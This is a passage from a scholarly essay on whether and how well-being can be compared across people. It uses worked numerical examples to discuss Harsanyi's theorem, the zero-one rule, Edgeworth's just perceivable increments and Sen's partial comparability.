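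A defender could reply that these preferences aren't fully rational. If rational people always respect the facts about who is better off, Neil has to accept Olga's ranking of her own possible lives, and the circle disappears. But if rational people can still disagree about other pairs of lives, neither life in such a pair can be better. If even one rational person thought education a curse, a life with more education could not be better than an otherwise identical life with less. Requiring rational preferences to match the facts about well-being exactly would end all disagreement, but the theory would then explain well-being and rational preferences in terms of each other. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and then defining rational people as those with true beliefs about arithmetic.

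They advise defenders of the preference view to look elsewhere, for instance to basic facts about how strongly people want things. Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, goes further, arguing that extended preferences cannot support comparisons at all. He takes this to refute the idea that preferences are our only source of information about well-being. The legal scholar Matthew Adler has tried to save the approach by replacing empathy with sympathy. Somebody born in 1980 cannot imagine having been born in the first century BC without ceasing to be who she is, but she can ask what she would want for such a person if she cared about him. Gandjour replies that even this gives only an ordinal comparison, which is not enough to add up well-being across people.

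### What the aggregation theorem leaves open

In 1955 Harsanyi gave a second argument, which doesn't require anybody to imagine being somebody else. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, state a version with three assumptions:

- Everyone's preferences over lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and so do those of an observer who ranks the lotteries for society.
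- If everyone likes one lottery at least as well as another, so does the observer, and if somebody also strictly prefers it, then she does too.
- For each person there are two lotteries between which he has a preference and everybody else is indifferent.

It follows that the observer ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of people's utilities, with a positive weight for each person. Roughly, this is because she must be indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is, so her ranking can depend only on people's utilities. Her utility for a lottery is the average over its possible outcomes, and so is each person's. For all of these to be averages, her utility must be the sum of people's utilities, each multiplied by a constant.

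The theorem does not fix the constants. In the earlier choice between policies A and B, an observer could prefer A, prefer B or be indifferent and still satisfy the assumptions. We can infer an exchange rate from any observer's choices, but we still need a reason to trust that observer.

Amartya Sen also objected, in an argument Weymark later formalised, that lottery utilities are only one way to represent a person's preferences. If none of the numbers are negative, squaring every lottery's utility keeps the lotteries in the same order, so the squares represent the preferences too. If the squares are the true measure of well-being, Harsanyi's observer is not adding up well-being. Calling the result utilitarian requires the same assumption as reading the traveller's 0.75 as a measure of how good Bangkok is for her.

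### The zero-one rule

A simple way to fix the weights is to give everybody's scale the same length, from 0 to 1, as the zero-one rule does.

Suppose a town must choose between two plans, X and Y. Ann's scale runs from 0 to 10, with X at 6 and Y at 3. Ben's runs from 0 to 4, with X at 1 and Y at 3.

| | Ann | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, if the raw numbers share a unit | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Y, if the raw numbers share a unit | 3 | 3 | 6 |
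| X, under the zero-one rule | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Y, under the zero-one rule | 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.05 |

Ann has 3 more units under X than under Y, and Ben has 2 fewer, so X is better only if one of Ben's units is worth less than 1.5 of Ann's. Adding the raw numbers assumes their units are worth the same, which makes X better. The zero-one rule equates Ben's range of 4 units with Ann's range of 10, so each of his units is worth 2.5 of hers and Y is better.

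Adding up utilities after rescaling them like this is called relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, prove that it is the only method that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's conditions. Their main change is to the independence condition, which they describe as dropping the requirement that society's ranking be insensitive to how intense people's preferences are.

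Karni and Weymark defend the rule by measuring the strength of a preference in probability. Ann is indifferent between X and a gamble with a 60% chance of her best outcome and a 40% chance of her worst. For Y, the equivalent gamble has a 30% chance of her best outcome, so moving from Y to X is worth 30 percentage points to her. Moving from X to Y is worth 50 points to Ben. They add an impartiality condition, which says that society should be indifferent between two options if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength by this measure and everyone else is indifferent. Together with Harsanyi's assumptions, this gives everyone's rescaled utility the same weight. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that using this measure to compare people is a normative judgment, and that it treats people as if they had equal capacities for well-being "even if they do not". They cite Robbins in support.

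People of modest or extravagant wants are a problem for the rule. Suppose that the raw numbers really did share a unit. Ben's wants are modest, and the best thing that could happen to him would be worth only 4, against 10 for Ann. The rule nevertheless counts these as equal, so each of his small gains gets extra weight. If he then conceived a longing for something extravagant, worth 12, his figures would shrink to about 0.08 for X and 0.25 for Y. X would now win by 0.68 to 0.55, although neither plan had become any better or worse for anybody. Grilo, who posted the summary of Hausman's article, dislikes the rule because it seems to make a bacterium's step from its worst state to its best as important as a human being's. (Somebody replied that this follows only if bacteria have preferences of a morally relevant kind.)

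Hausman, who blames such results on the preference view, points out that very modest or very extravagant wants may not survive if we count only rational preferences, which would answer part of the objection. Other defenders say that the rule was never meant to describe how much people enjoy things. As Fleurbaey and Zuber report in *Fair Utilitarianism* (2021), these defenders think it is fair to treat everyone's best outcome as equal in social decisions, and likewise everyone's worst. This is a good reason to use something like the rule in an election, where we want each voter to have the same influence. It is much less convincing in an example they take from Luce and Raiffa, where a rich person and a poor one gamble over a dollar. If these small gambles are the only options, the rule treats winning the dollar as equally important to both.

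The result depends heavily on which outcomes we include when we identify each person's best and worst. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) discuss a choice that affects five kindergarten children. Under option *x*, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies a terrible death. Under option *y*, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If we include only these two options, each child's better option scores 1 and the other scores 0, so *x* wins by 4 to 1. If we include every possible outcome, such as the death of one of the other four, then losing one toy in a thousand lowers a child's score by almost nothing, and *y* wins by nearly 5 to 4. Peitler and Schlag prove that each version of the rule follows from its own attractive set of conditions.

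The wider version is clearly better for the children, but it makes the verdict depend on remote possibilities. *Social Choice and Individual Values*, the 1951 book in which Arrow set out his theorem, already contained this complaint. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) describes relative utilitarianism as sensitive to adding or removing dominated alternatives, which are options worse for people than something else available. Suppose we add a disaster to Ann and Ben's possible outcomes, at 0 on Ann's scale and −4 on Ben's. Both think it worse than X and Y, and nobody would choose it. But Ben's scale is now twice as long, so his preference for Y counts for half as much, and X wins by 1.225 to 1.175. A similar difficulty arises at the top of the scale if the outcomes are incomes, since there is no highest possible income.

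Fleurbaey and Zuber propose a different rule, which sets each person's unit so that one more pound is worth the same to everybody at the poverty line. If people are averse to risk, each extra pound adds less utility than the one before, so a pound is worth more to anybody below the line than to anybody above it. Moving a pound from someone above the line to someone below it therefore always raises the total. If we instead put the worst outcome at 0 and the poverty line at 1, such a transfer can lower the total, because a very cautious person just below the line may gain less from a pound than a less cautious person just above it would lose. Fleurbaey and Zuber think that this scaling penalises caution in an odd way, and they offer their rule partly because it gives the poor priority. Anyone who adopts it for that reason can't use the totals as independent evidence that the poor should have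 priority.

### A change that everyone values equally

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, look for a unit outside people's minds. Suppose everyone's utility is the number of grams of silver they have plus some personal function of the amount of wine they have. Tastes in wine may vary in any way, but *t* more grams of silver always add exactly *t* to anyone's utility, so silver can serve as a common unit.

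Their idea is to do without the silver. They define a "virtual commodity" as a family of changes to the state of the world, one for each amount *t*. Adding none of it changes nothing, and adding some and then some more is the same as adding the total at once. It could be a physical good or, for example, a proportional increase in everything a person consumes. The commodity is a unit for somebody's utility *u* if, for every state *x* and every feasible amount *t*,

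*u*(*x* plus *t* units) = *u*(*x*) + *t*.

A group's utilities are comparable, in their sense, if one virtual commodity meets this condition for all of them.

Every utility function has some unit of this kind, and choosing the unit fixes the function except for an added constant. Finding one unit that works for several people at once is harder. Caradonna and Raines prove that, given a mild regularity condition, a shared unit exists exactly when every state of the world allows some small change that raises everybody's utility at the same rate. We can check this for each state by listing how fast each person's utility rises with each feature of the state. Such a change exists exactly when no set of weights, positive or negative and adding up to 1, makes the weighted lists sum to zero. If people's wants are so opposed that no change would please all of them, no shared unit exists, whatever numbers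 we use to represent their preferences.

The test also rules out Jevons's thousandfold difference. Suppose that Ann and Ben have the same preferences over the same outcomes, but all of Ben's utilities are a thousand times Ann's. Any change that adds 1 to hers adds 1,000 to his, so they have no shared unit in this sense. Caradonna and Raines ask when a planner can consistently treat people's utilities as amounts of the same thing, and they say that they make no claim about the "literal felicities" people experience. The result would be absurd if the theory were about feelings, since one person could surely feel things more strongly than another. Caradonna and Raines also prove that a planner who relies on such a unit, and otherwise meets conditions like Arrow's, must rank outcomes by the sum of utilities.

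There is often more than one shared unit. For preferences over lotteries, we can use any shift of probability from one outcome to another as the unit, as long as everybody welcomes it. Suppose Ann and Ben agree about which outcome is worst and which is best. They would then both welcome a shift of probability from the worst outcome to the best, to X, or to Y. The table shows the results of applying Caradonna and Raines's method with each of these shifts as the unit. For example, moving all the probability from the worst outcome to Y gives Ann 3 of her raw units and Ben 3 of his, so we divide both scales by 3.

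| Unit: a shift from the worst outcome to | Raw units for Ann and Ben | Exchange rate | Total for X | Total for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 3 and 3 | 1 | 2.33 | 2.00 |
| the best outcome | 10 and 4 | 2.5 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| X | 6 and 1 | 6 | 2.00 | 3.50 |

The shift to Y leads to the same choice as adding the raw numbers, and the shift to the best outcome gives relative utilitarianism. Another possible unit is a proportional increase in the chance of avoiding the worst outcome. Adding utilities in that unit amounts to multiplying people's distances from their worst outcome, a method economists call the Nash social welfare function. Y also scores higher by this method, with 3 × 3 = 9 against 6 × 1 = 6. Caradonna and Raines show that when a group's preferences are varied enough, every shared unit is a shift of probability, a proportional increase of this kind, or a mixture of the two.

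Their results also count against adding up money-metric utility across households, a common practice in applied economics that the economist Paul Samuelson called a "perversion". A person's money-metric utility is the amount of money that would make her as well off as she is now at some fixed set of prices, so it looks like a natural common unit.

In one of Caradonna and Raines's examples, three households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2, and spend 20%, 50% and 80% of their income on the first of two goods. Reform A raises the price of that good, reform B raises the price of the other, and both bring in the same revenue. The households share a unit, a proportional change in everything they consume. In that unit, a household's loss from a price rise is the percentage increase times the share of its budget spent on the good. The total loss is about 0.65 under reform A and 0.88 under reform B, so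 A is better. The sum of money-metric utilities falls by about 1.55 under A and 1.31 under B, so by that measure B is better. The rankings differ because the money measure gives a proportional loss to the richest household three times the weight of the same loss to the first household, and the richest household loses most under A.

Caradonna and Raines call the money-metric sum incoherent because no common unit underlies it. Their approach has the advantage that it can rule out a method without appealing to ethics. But their preferred total counts a 1% loss equally for rich and poor. Many people would find that fairer than counting each pound equally, others would want to give the poor still more weight, and the mathematics does not settle which view is right.

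### Discovering a unit or choosing one

If we switch from kilograms to pounds, we multiply everybody's weight by the same 2.2, which can't change who is heavier. But when we switch from the unit based on Y to the one based on the best outcome, we multiply Ann's numbers by 3/10 and Ben's by 3/4, and his loss from choosing X becomes larger than her gain. So choosing between these two units means deciding which gains are equal, whereas kilograms and pounds are different units for the same quantity.

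Harsanyi thought the question had a true answer, which the observer tries to estimate. If he was right, at most one exchange rate is correct, and the zero-one rule is a guess that is accurate only if people's ranges are alike. For Karni and Weymark, the rule reflects a decision not to count such differences rather than an estimate, so evidence that Ann has a greater capacity for happiness than Ben would not refute them. Caradonna and Raines use mathematics to determine whether a unit passes their test, but when several pass, they say that choosing between them takes "additional economic or normative considerations". On the preference view, it is hard to see what further fact could decide the matter. If well-being is a feeling, there may be such a fact, but none of these rules measures it.

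A moral decision can make the exchange rate exact, just as a law that gives each adult one vote makes their votes exactly equal. Careful measurement is still worthwhile after such a decision. If a town adopts the zero-one rule but puts X at 0.25 on Ben's scale when it should be at 0.5, it will choose Y by 1.05 to 0.85 when X should have won by 1.1 to 1.05.

More measurement would not help someone who thinks that all three units in the table are equally defensible. The exchange rates of 1, 2.5 and 6 all come from the same numbers, which the example assumes we know perfectly. Sometimes the choice of unit makes no difference. If Y were at 5 on Ann's scale instead of 3, Y would win on every row. In the original case the winner depends on the row, and a report that gave only the totals of 1.05 and 0.85 would make the choice look much more settled than it is.

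## The view that the smallest noticeable difference is the unit

The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed in *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879) that the smallest increases in pleasure people can perceive are all equal, whoever has them and whatever the pleasure. This makes the smallest noticeable increase the unit, whereas the zero-one rule takes its unit from the whole length of a person's scale. On this view, if one pleasure is three such increases above zero and another is one, an hour of the first for one person is worth as much as an hour of the second for three people.

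### Edgeworth's first principle

In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Edgeworth explained that a sum of happiness depends on how many people feel it, for how long and how intensely. The number of people can be taken from a census and the time from a clock. Intensity is harder to measure, and he used the just perceivable increment as its unit. He admitted that these "atoms of pleasure" are hard to pick out and that nobody can count them exactly, but he thought we can often tell which of two situations contains more of them.

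Edgeworth first argued that one person's just perceivable increments of pleasure are all equal. If she preferred one to another, the preferred one would have to be more pleasurable, so it would contain at least two increments and wouldn't be the smallest. But he called the equality "a first principle incapable of proof", and compared it to the rule in probability that cases count as equally likely when we are equally undecided about them.

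Edgeworth then challenged Jevons, who was willing to calculate with one person's pleasures but not to compare different people's. Edgeworth argued that adding up one's own pleasures already takes an axiom nobody can prove, and that extending that axiom to other people is no more mysterious. We know less about other people's increments of pleasure than about our own, but he expected averages over many people to make up for that.

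The reply is fair within its limits, but the argument about one person relies on her preferring one increment to another, and nobody has both Ann's increment and Ben's to choose between. If Ben had Jevons's thousandfold sensitivity, his smallest perceptible increment would be a thousand times larger than Ann's, yet Edgeworth's principle would count the two as equal.

### From a limit of perception to a unit

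Economists now state the idea in terms of preferences. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, start from an example by the psychologist Duncan Luce. A coffee drinker can't tell a cup without sugar from a cup with one grain, or one grain from two, and so on. She is indifferent between each cup and the next, but she does care whether she gets no sugar or two spoonfuls. So her indifference isn't transitive, which violates another of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

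In Luce's model, such a person has a utility *u* and a threshold *d*, and she prefers *x* to *y* exactly when

*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*) > *d*.

If neither option is ahead by more than *d*, she is indifferent. This makes her utility nearly cardinal. We can normally stretch part of an ordinal scale as we like, but here stretching it would change which pairs of options are more than *d* apart. If moving from a bedsit to a flat is worth between four and five thresholds on one set of numbers, it is worth between four and five on every other set that fits her preferences with the same *d*. Only the positions within a single threshold remain free. (Nothing guarantees that this scale will agree with the one from her choices between lotteries.)

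A step is a change of exactly *d*. The number of steps a person gains doesn't depend on the scale we use for their utility. In the earlier choice, policy A was worth 3 of Ann's units and policy B was worth 2 of Ben's. If Ann's threshold is 0.5 and Ben's is 0.25, Ann gains 6 steps under A and Ben gains 8 under B, so B is better. Doubling Ben's numbers raises his gain to 4 and his threshold to 0.5, so he still gains 8 steps. Dividing each person's utility by *d*, which is the same as giving it a weight of 1/*d*, therefore fixes the exchange rate between their units. One of Ben's original units is worth 0.5/0.25 = 2 of Ann's.

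This is a partial answer to Robbins, who said that the law of diminishing marginal utility has no bearing on how one person's pound compares with another's. Argenziano and Gilboa point out that a starving person notices the first dollar a day, and even the first ten cents, while somebody who spends $500 a day is unlikely to notice one dollar more. A given sum therefore buys more noticeable steps for the poor person, and in principle we could learn this from their choices. The unit also avoids one weakness of the zero-one rule, because adding a remote disaster to the possible outcomes lengthens Ben's scale but doesn't change his threshold.

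We might be able to learn from people's choices how many steps each person gains, but we can't learn from them that one person's step matters as much as another's. Argenziano and Gilboa accept this and argue separately that the steps matter equally.

### Two routes to the sum

Ng's *Bentham or Bergson?* (1975) gives the earlier of two derivations, which rests on a condition he calls the Weak Majority Preference Criterion. Under this condition, social welfare is higher in *x* than in *y* if at least half the population prefers *x* and nobody prefers *y*, with a small adjustment for odd numbers of people. Because people can lose something without noticing, the condition ranks the noticed gains of one half above the unnoticed losses of the other. This is easy to miss, since nobody objects to the change.

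An example with four people shows how a sum follows from this. Suppose Ann and Ben each gain exactly one step while Carol and Dan each lose one. If the gains were slightly larger, Ann and Ben would notice them and welfare would rise. If the losses were slightly larger, Carol and Dan would notice them and welfare would fall. Assuming that welfare doesn't jump, it must stay the same when each change is exactly one step. Now suppose that Ann and Carol gain a step while Ben and Dan lose one. Welfare again stays the same. After both changes, Ben and Carol are back where they started, Ann is two steps up and Dan is two steps down. The same reasoning works for any pair, so two steps for one person always balance two steps for another, and social welfare is the unweighted sum of everybody's steps.

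Argenziano and Gilboa use a different condition, Consistency, which says that if only Ann's goods change, society prefers the change exactly when she does. They also assume that society, like each person, has a threshold. Society must then prefer the change if Ann gains slightly more than one step and be indifferent if she gains exactly one, so one step for Ann raises society's number by exactly society's threshold. The same is true of Ben, however much Ann has. If two distributions of goods differ by whole steps for each person, we can get from one to the other by moving one person one step at a time. Each step adds or subtracts the same amount, so society's number depends only on the total of people's utilities. For fractions of a step, the theorem guarantees only that society's number rises when somebody's utility does.

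Argenziano and Gilboa call their result weighted utilitarianism and Ng calls his unweighted, but Ng points out that the two differ only in how they scale the numbers. He also notes that Consistency is plausible only if people care only about their own goods. If Ben envies Ann or breathes her smoke, her preference alone shouldn't settle the matter. Ng proposes holding other people's utility fixed instead of their goods, although market choices would then no longer supply all the information.

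The result depends mainly on the part of Consistency that requires society to be indifferent whenever Ann is. Without it, society could count each of Ben's steps three times, or not add steps at all. The requirement makes everyone's threshold equal to society's, and therefore to everyone else's. Argenziano and Gilboa concede that this is an implicit comparison between people. The comparison is less obvious than Edgeworth's, but someone who doubts that Ann's step and Ben's matter equally has no reason to accept that society should start to care exactly where each of them does.

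Alexandrie (2023) proves in *Two impossibility results for social choice under individual indifference intransitivity* that the two conditions also conflict. Suppose, using Argenziano and Gilboa's formula, that Ann gains two steps and Ben loses one. Ann notices and Ben doesn't, so Ng's condition requires society to prefer the change. But the total rises by only one step, which does not exceed society's threshold, so under the formula society is indifferent. Alexandrie's other theorem shows that Consistency also conflicts with the rule that if society is indifferent to each of two people's changes separately, it should be indifferent to both together. If Ann and Ben each gain exactly one step, neither notices, and society is indifferent to each gain separately. But together the gains raise the total by two steps, so under the formula society prefers the combined change even though neither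 person can detect it.

Ng, who finds both conditions compelling, could keep his sum by giving up society's threshold. Welfare would then rise whenever Ann's utility did, even by half a step, which she couldn't notice, and Consistency would fail. Argenziano and Gilboa also mention this option, but it would require them to assume directly that a gain of one step counts equally for society whoever gets it, which is very close to Edgeworth's axiom.

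### Thresholds in the laboratory

The model assumes that each person has a sharp threshold, but experiments on perception do not show one. In a 1984 study that Woodford (2019) describes in *Modeling Imprecision in Perception, Valuation and Choice*, people glanced at two sheets covered with typed Xs and judged which had more. They were right more often as the difference grew, with no point at which they went from guessing to knowing.

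A standard model, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927, explains this with noise in the nervous system. Each stimulus *x* produces an internal signal with average *m*(*x*) and random variation of standard deviation *ν*, and people choose whichever stimulus gives the stronger signal. The chance of judging *x*₂ to be greater than *x*₁ is then

Φ( (*m*(*x*₂) − *m*(*x*₁)) / (√2 *ν*) ),

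where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It equals one half when the stimuli are the same and rises smoothly towards one.

To get a threshold from this curve, we have to choose how reliable a judgment must be. Psychologists usually choose 75%, but 90% would be just as legitimate and would make the threshold about 1.9 times as large. If everybody's curve has the same shape, the choice doesn't affect the exchange rate, because all the thresholds grow in proportion, but it does if the shapes differ. Suppose Ann and Ben have equally noisy signals, but on one trial in ten Ben's attention wanders and he guesses. The table gives their thresholds as multiples of *ν*.

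| Reliability required | Ann's threshold | Ben's threshold | Ben's unit in Ann's units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.95 | 1.08 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 1.81 | 2.25 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 2.33 | none | 0 |

Ben can never reach 95% reliability, so at that standard he has no noticeable differences and his well-being gets no weight. Few people would accept that, but the theory gives no reason to prefer 75%. Argenziano and Gilboa suggest using every level of reliability at once, which would let the sum include fractions of a step. They say this would require Consistency at every level and further conditions to link the levels. For Ann and Ben, the exchange rate differs from level to level.

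A threshold taken directly from someone's choices may partly reflect what she expects and what she stands to win, as well as how sensitive she is. In a hearing experiment that Woodford describes, the same listener answered differently about the same two sounds when the experimenters changed how often each one occurred or how much they paid for recognising it.

The laboratory evidence supports one part of the argument. With 25 Xs on the first sheet, people needed a difference of about 3.1 Xs to be right three quarters of the time. They needed a difference of 11.7 with 100 Xs and 32.3 with 400. Psychologists find similar patterns for weight, length, brightness and loudness. If money works the same way, an extra dollar buys fewer steps for the rich. But the experiments measure differences in stimuli, not the differences in pleasure that Edgeworth used as his unit.

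### Sharper perception and greater weight

Weighting people by 1/*d* gives more weight to those with finer discrimination. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, think this often matches ordinary moral judgment. Jim uses a wheelchair and his colleague Bob can walk, and there is one reserved parking space. Two steps up to the door are a noticeable burden for Jim and not for Bob, so Jim should have the space. (Bob could pretend that stairs distress him, but they reply that society won't believe everybody who tries this.)

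By the same arithmetic, if an expert can distinguish many grades of wine between a cheap bottle and a fine one, and a novice can't tell the two apart, the expert should get the fine one. Argenziano and Gilboa admit that this seems unfair, and they attribute the unfairness to the fact that taste comes from practice, which the rich can afford. In a model with two periods, drinking good wine now makes a person more sensitive later, so it can be worth giving the novice some early on in order to have two people who appreciate it. This is a reasonable answer for novices who can learn, but it doesn't help someone whose palate will never improve, or an old man whose senses have dulled and who can now distinguish fewer grades between a poor dinner and a good one.

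Edgeworth accepted such conclusions. He held that people with equal capacity for pleasure should get equal means, and that those with more capacity should generally get more. He thought the privileges of rank, talent and the male sex had some utilitarian basis in "supposed differences of capacity", and that votes might reflect capacity for happiness as well as wisdom. In a famine, though, he thought people should get equal shares even if their capacities differed, because no refined pleasure could make up for extreme privation. He had no measurements of anybody's capacity. His application of the theory to women and the lower classes mostly shows how easily people can build their own prejudices into a supposed measure of sensitivity.

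People can also notice a difference without caring about it. Argenziano and Gilboa partly allow for this. Their threshold concerns preference, so if Ann can tell two shades of paint apart but likes them equally, the difference doesn't count. They can't so easily allow for somebody who has many slight preferences. Suppose that Ann, when she is free of pain, prefers each of 21 wines to the one below it. The best is then more than 20 steps above the worst. Suppose also that, while drinking the best wine, she could go from no pain to severe pain in 15 increases, each too small to notice. Severe pain is then at most 15 steps worse for her than no pain. So she would rather have severe pain and the best wine than no pain and the worst wine.

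Hardly anybody would. The theorem assumes a utility function with one threshold for everything a person cares about, and a person with those thresholds has no such function. Edgeworth could reply that the wines differ by 20 perceptible steps in flavour but only one or two in pleasure. That seems right, but steps of pleasure are much harder to count than steps of flavour, and we can no longer learn much about their number from how finely a person can distinguish tastes.

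### Differences that nobody notices

If the smallest noticeable difference is the unit, we still have to decide what half a unit is worth. *Quality Precision* (Ben, 2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a case in which the choice depends on the answer. (This Ben is not the one in the earlier examples.) Ordinary ice cream is worth 100 points of enjoyment. People can tell it from an 80-point ice cream in one tasting and will usually prefer it to a 90-point one, but they would need hundreds of blind tastings to tell it from a 99-point one. We can give a million people 100 points each, or a million and one people 99 points each.

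The first option totals 100,000,000 points and the second 99,000,099, so the first is ahead by 999,901. But the second option serves one more person, and none of the others could notice their loss.

The example fits Thurstone's model quite well. If about 400 tastings are enough to distinguish the two ice creams, a taster must be right about 55% of the time. The model implies that she would be right 75% of the time about a difference of 5.4 points, 90% of the time about 10 points and 99% of the time about 20. One point is therefore a little less than a fifth of a step at the usual 75% threshold. If fractions of a step count, under the second option the million people lose about 186,000 steps in total and the extra person gains about 18. If fractions count for nothing, the million lose nothing and the 18 steps make the second option better. Argenziano and Gilboa's theorem doesn't settle whether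 fractions count, because it adds up only whole steps.

The best argument for counting unnoticed differences is that they add up to noticeable ones. Suppose a manufacturer lowers the quality of its ice cream one point at a time, from 100 to 80, and no customer notices any single change. If none of the changes reduced anyone's enjoyment, the 80-point ice cream would be as enjoyable as the original, and everybody can taste that it isn't. Being equally enjoyable must therefore differ from being indistinguishable, because only the first is transitive. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar point with a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that imperceptibly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. The victims end up in agony, and Parfit thought that each torturer acts wrongly even though no victim could detect the effect of his button press.

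The argument shows only that some of the twenty changes reduce enjoyment, and the whole loss could come from one or two of them. But someone who doesn't know which ones should still expect an average loss of one point per change, which is a large expected loss across a million people.

The opposing argument in the essay is that enjoyment happens in the mind, so it is hard to see how someone can enjoy one thing more than another if she can't tell the difference. A piece of string, by contrast, can be longer than another by less than our ruler can show. Alexandrie quotes the philosopher Lars Bergström, who held that a change in well-being has "to be noticeable to count for something". On this view, we should compare each ice cream directly with the original, counting the whole difference for the 80-point ice cream and nothing for the 99-point one.

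That is coherent for a single choice, but it has an awkward result when choices repeat. If we lower everyone by one point to serve one extra person, and do this twenty times, each change looks like an improvement. We end up with 1,000,020 people at 80 points, a total of 80,001,600, and a million of them can easily tell that they are worse off than when we started. Someone who takes Bergström's view has to judge the whole series at once, and so has to consider both earlier and later decisions.

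Graded discrimination also makes "nobody can tell" an exaggeration. One reader of the essay suggested that about 1% of the million would notice. If each person had a 55% chance of picking the better ice cream in a single blind tasting, about 550,000 would pick it, 100,000 more than would pick the worse one, though each would feel he was nearly guessing. This would show that the difference reaches the nervous system, but not that anyone enjoys the better ice cream more. In Woodford's account, the internal signal is evidence the brain uses to reach a judgment, so it could affect a choice without affecting a feeling.

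The essayist leans towards counting unnoticed differences, and describes having a painful migraine for more than an hour before noticing it. During that hour the essayist put off work, skipped a cup of tea and kept adjusting the screen's brightness. But the pain was easy to detect once the essayist paid attention to it, whereas no amount of attention in one tasting would separate 100 points from 99. The migraine is better evidence that people overlook feelings than that they have feelings too slight to detect. The argument from the twenty changes is much stronger, and on balance it makes the case for counting unnoticed differences better than the case against.

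### A floor in the person or in the instrument

Edgeworth compared the just perceivable increment to a force just large enough to overcome friction and turn a balance. A smaller force is still a force, even though it doesn't move the balance. If well-being is like that, the threshold is a limit of the person's judgment, which we use to measure well-being, and well-being itself can change by smaller amounts. More data can lower this limit, since hundreds of tastings reveal differences that one tasting doesn't. A policy that raises everybody's enjoyment by a hundredth of a just perceivable increment would then do some good, and a sufficiently large study might detect it.

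If Bergström is right, the limit on precision lies in the person, so a better instrument wouldn't remove it. A brain scanner that registered a difference between 100 points and 99 would be measuring something other than a difference in well-being. Averages would also become ambiguous. Suppose a policy raises the average in a city of a million people by 0.05 of a step. It may have given 25,000 people two steps each, a total gain of 50,000 steps, or it may have given everyone a twentieth of a step, which on this view is no gain at all. We would need to know how the gains were spread to tell these cases apart, and a more precise average would not show that.

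## The view that comparisons are possible but only rough

Harsanyi's observer, the zero-one rule and Edgeworth's increments each give a single exchange rate between Ann's units and Ben's, while the sceptics think no such rate exists. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that economists had considered only these two extremes, although people often make judgments that require some comparability but far less than full comparability.

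Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, gives the burning of Rome as an example. We can be confident that the emperor Nero gained less from the fire than the other Romans together lost, even if we can't match everyone's utilities exactly. Suppose Nero gained 10 of his units and 100,000 Romans lost one of theirs each. The fire raised the total only if one of his units was worth more than 10,000 of theirs, which is ten times the difference in sensitivity that Jevons imagined. We can reject an exchange rate that high without knowing the true one, or even believing that there is one.

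### A range of exchange rates

Sen allows a range of exchange rates and calls one option better than another only if its total is higher at every rate in the range. Suppose Ann's weight is 1 and Ben's can be anything from 0.5 to 2, so that one of his units is worth between half and twice as much as one of hers. The table shows how each of two changes affects the total.

| Change | Ben's weight 0.5 | Ben's weight 1.4 | Ben's weight 2 |
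|---|---|---|---|
| Ann +5, Ben −2 | 4 | 2.2 | 1 |
| Ann +3, Ben −2 | 2 | 0.2 | −1 |

The change that gives Ann 5 is an improvement at every weight. The change that gives her 3 is undecided, because its total runs from −1 to 2. This is the earlier choice between policies A and B, since moving from B to A gives Ann 3 and costs Ben 2. If we had grounds for narrowing the range of weights to between 0.5 and 1.4, the total would always be positive, so this change would also be an improvement.

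An undecided change differs from one that leaves things equally good. If giving Ann 3 at Ben's expense were exactly as good as doing nothing, giving her 3.1 would be better than doing nothing. But with the original range, the total for 3.1 still runs from −0.9 to 2.1, so that change is also undecided.

The width of the range determines how many changes we can rank. The next table shows how much Ann must gain to make up for Ben's loss of 2.

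| Weights admitted for Ben | Better if Ann gains | Worse if Ann gains |
|---|---|---|
| Any positive number | (no gain is enough) | nothing |
| 0.5 to 2 | more than 4 | less than 1 |
| 0.5 to 1.4 | more than 2.8 | less than 1 |
| 1.2 only | more than 2.4 | less than 2.4 |

If we admit every positive weight, a change is an improvement only when somebody gains and nobody loses. Economists call this the Pareto order, and someone who rejects all comparisons between people can't rank options any further. Each time we narrow the range of weights, we keep the verdicts we already had and add new ones. With a single weight we can rank every pair of options, and the result is ordinary utilitarianism.

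Sen's method shows what follows from a range of exchange rates, but choosing the range requires a separate argument. Someone who found three common units equally defensible, with exchange rates of 1, 2.5 and 6, could admit all three. Someone else might start from what we know about human nervous systems and exclude anything beyond a factor of two.

### An incomplete ranking of lives

Sen's method starts with a cardinal scale for each person, whereas Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, starts by describing people's lives at a given moment. Each description combines a psychological state, which includes the person's beliefs, desires and memories, with a physical state, which includes her health, wealth and surroundings. Pivato then ranks these combinations by how well off the person is in each. The ranking must agree with how a person in each psychological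 state would rank physical states, but it may be incomplete, so that for some pairs of lives, neither is better and the two aren't equally good.

If Zara and her family are healthy and safe while Juan and his family are in a concentration camp, Zara is better off on any view of well-being. If their circumstances are about equal, there may be no answer to the question of who is better off.

Pivato argues that people already compare different minds when they plan their own lives. Somebody who saves for old age judges that the money will do more for her at seventy than it would now, although her tastes may be quite different by then. Somebody who seeks treatment for depression expects to become a person who wants different things and is better off. The saver can't remember being seventy, so she has to judge her future mind from what she knows about herself and about old people, which is fairly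 close to how she would judge a stranger's. This is a reply to a sceptic who objects that memory connects us with our past selves and nothing similar connects Ann with Ben.

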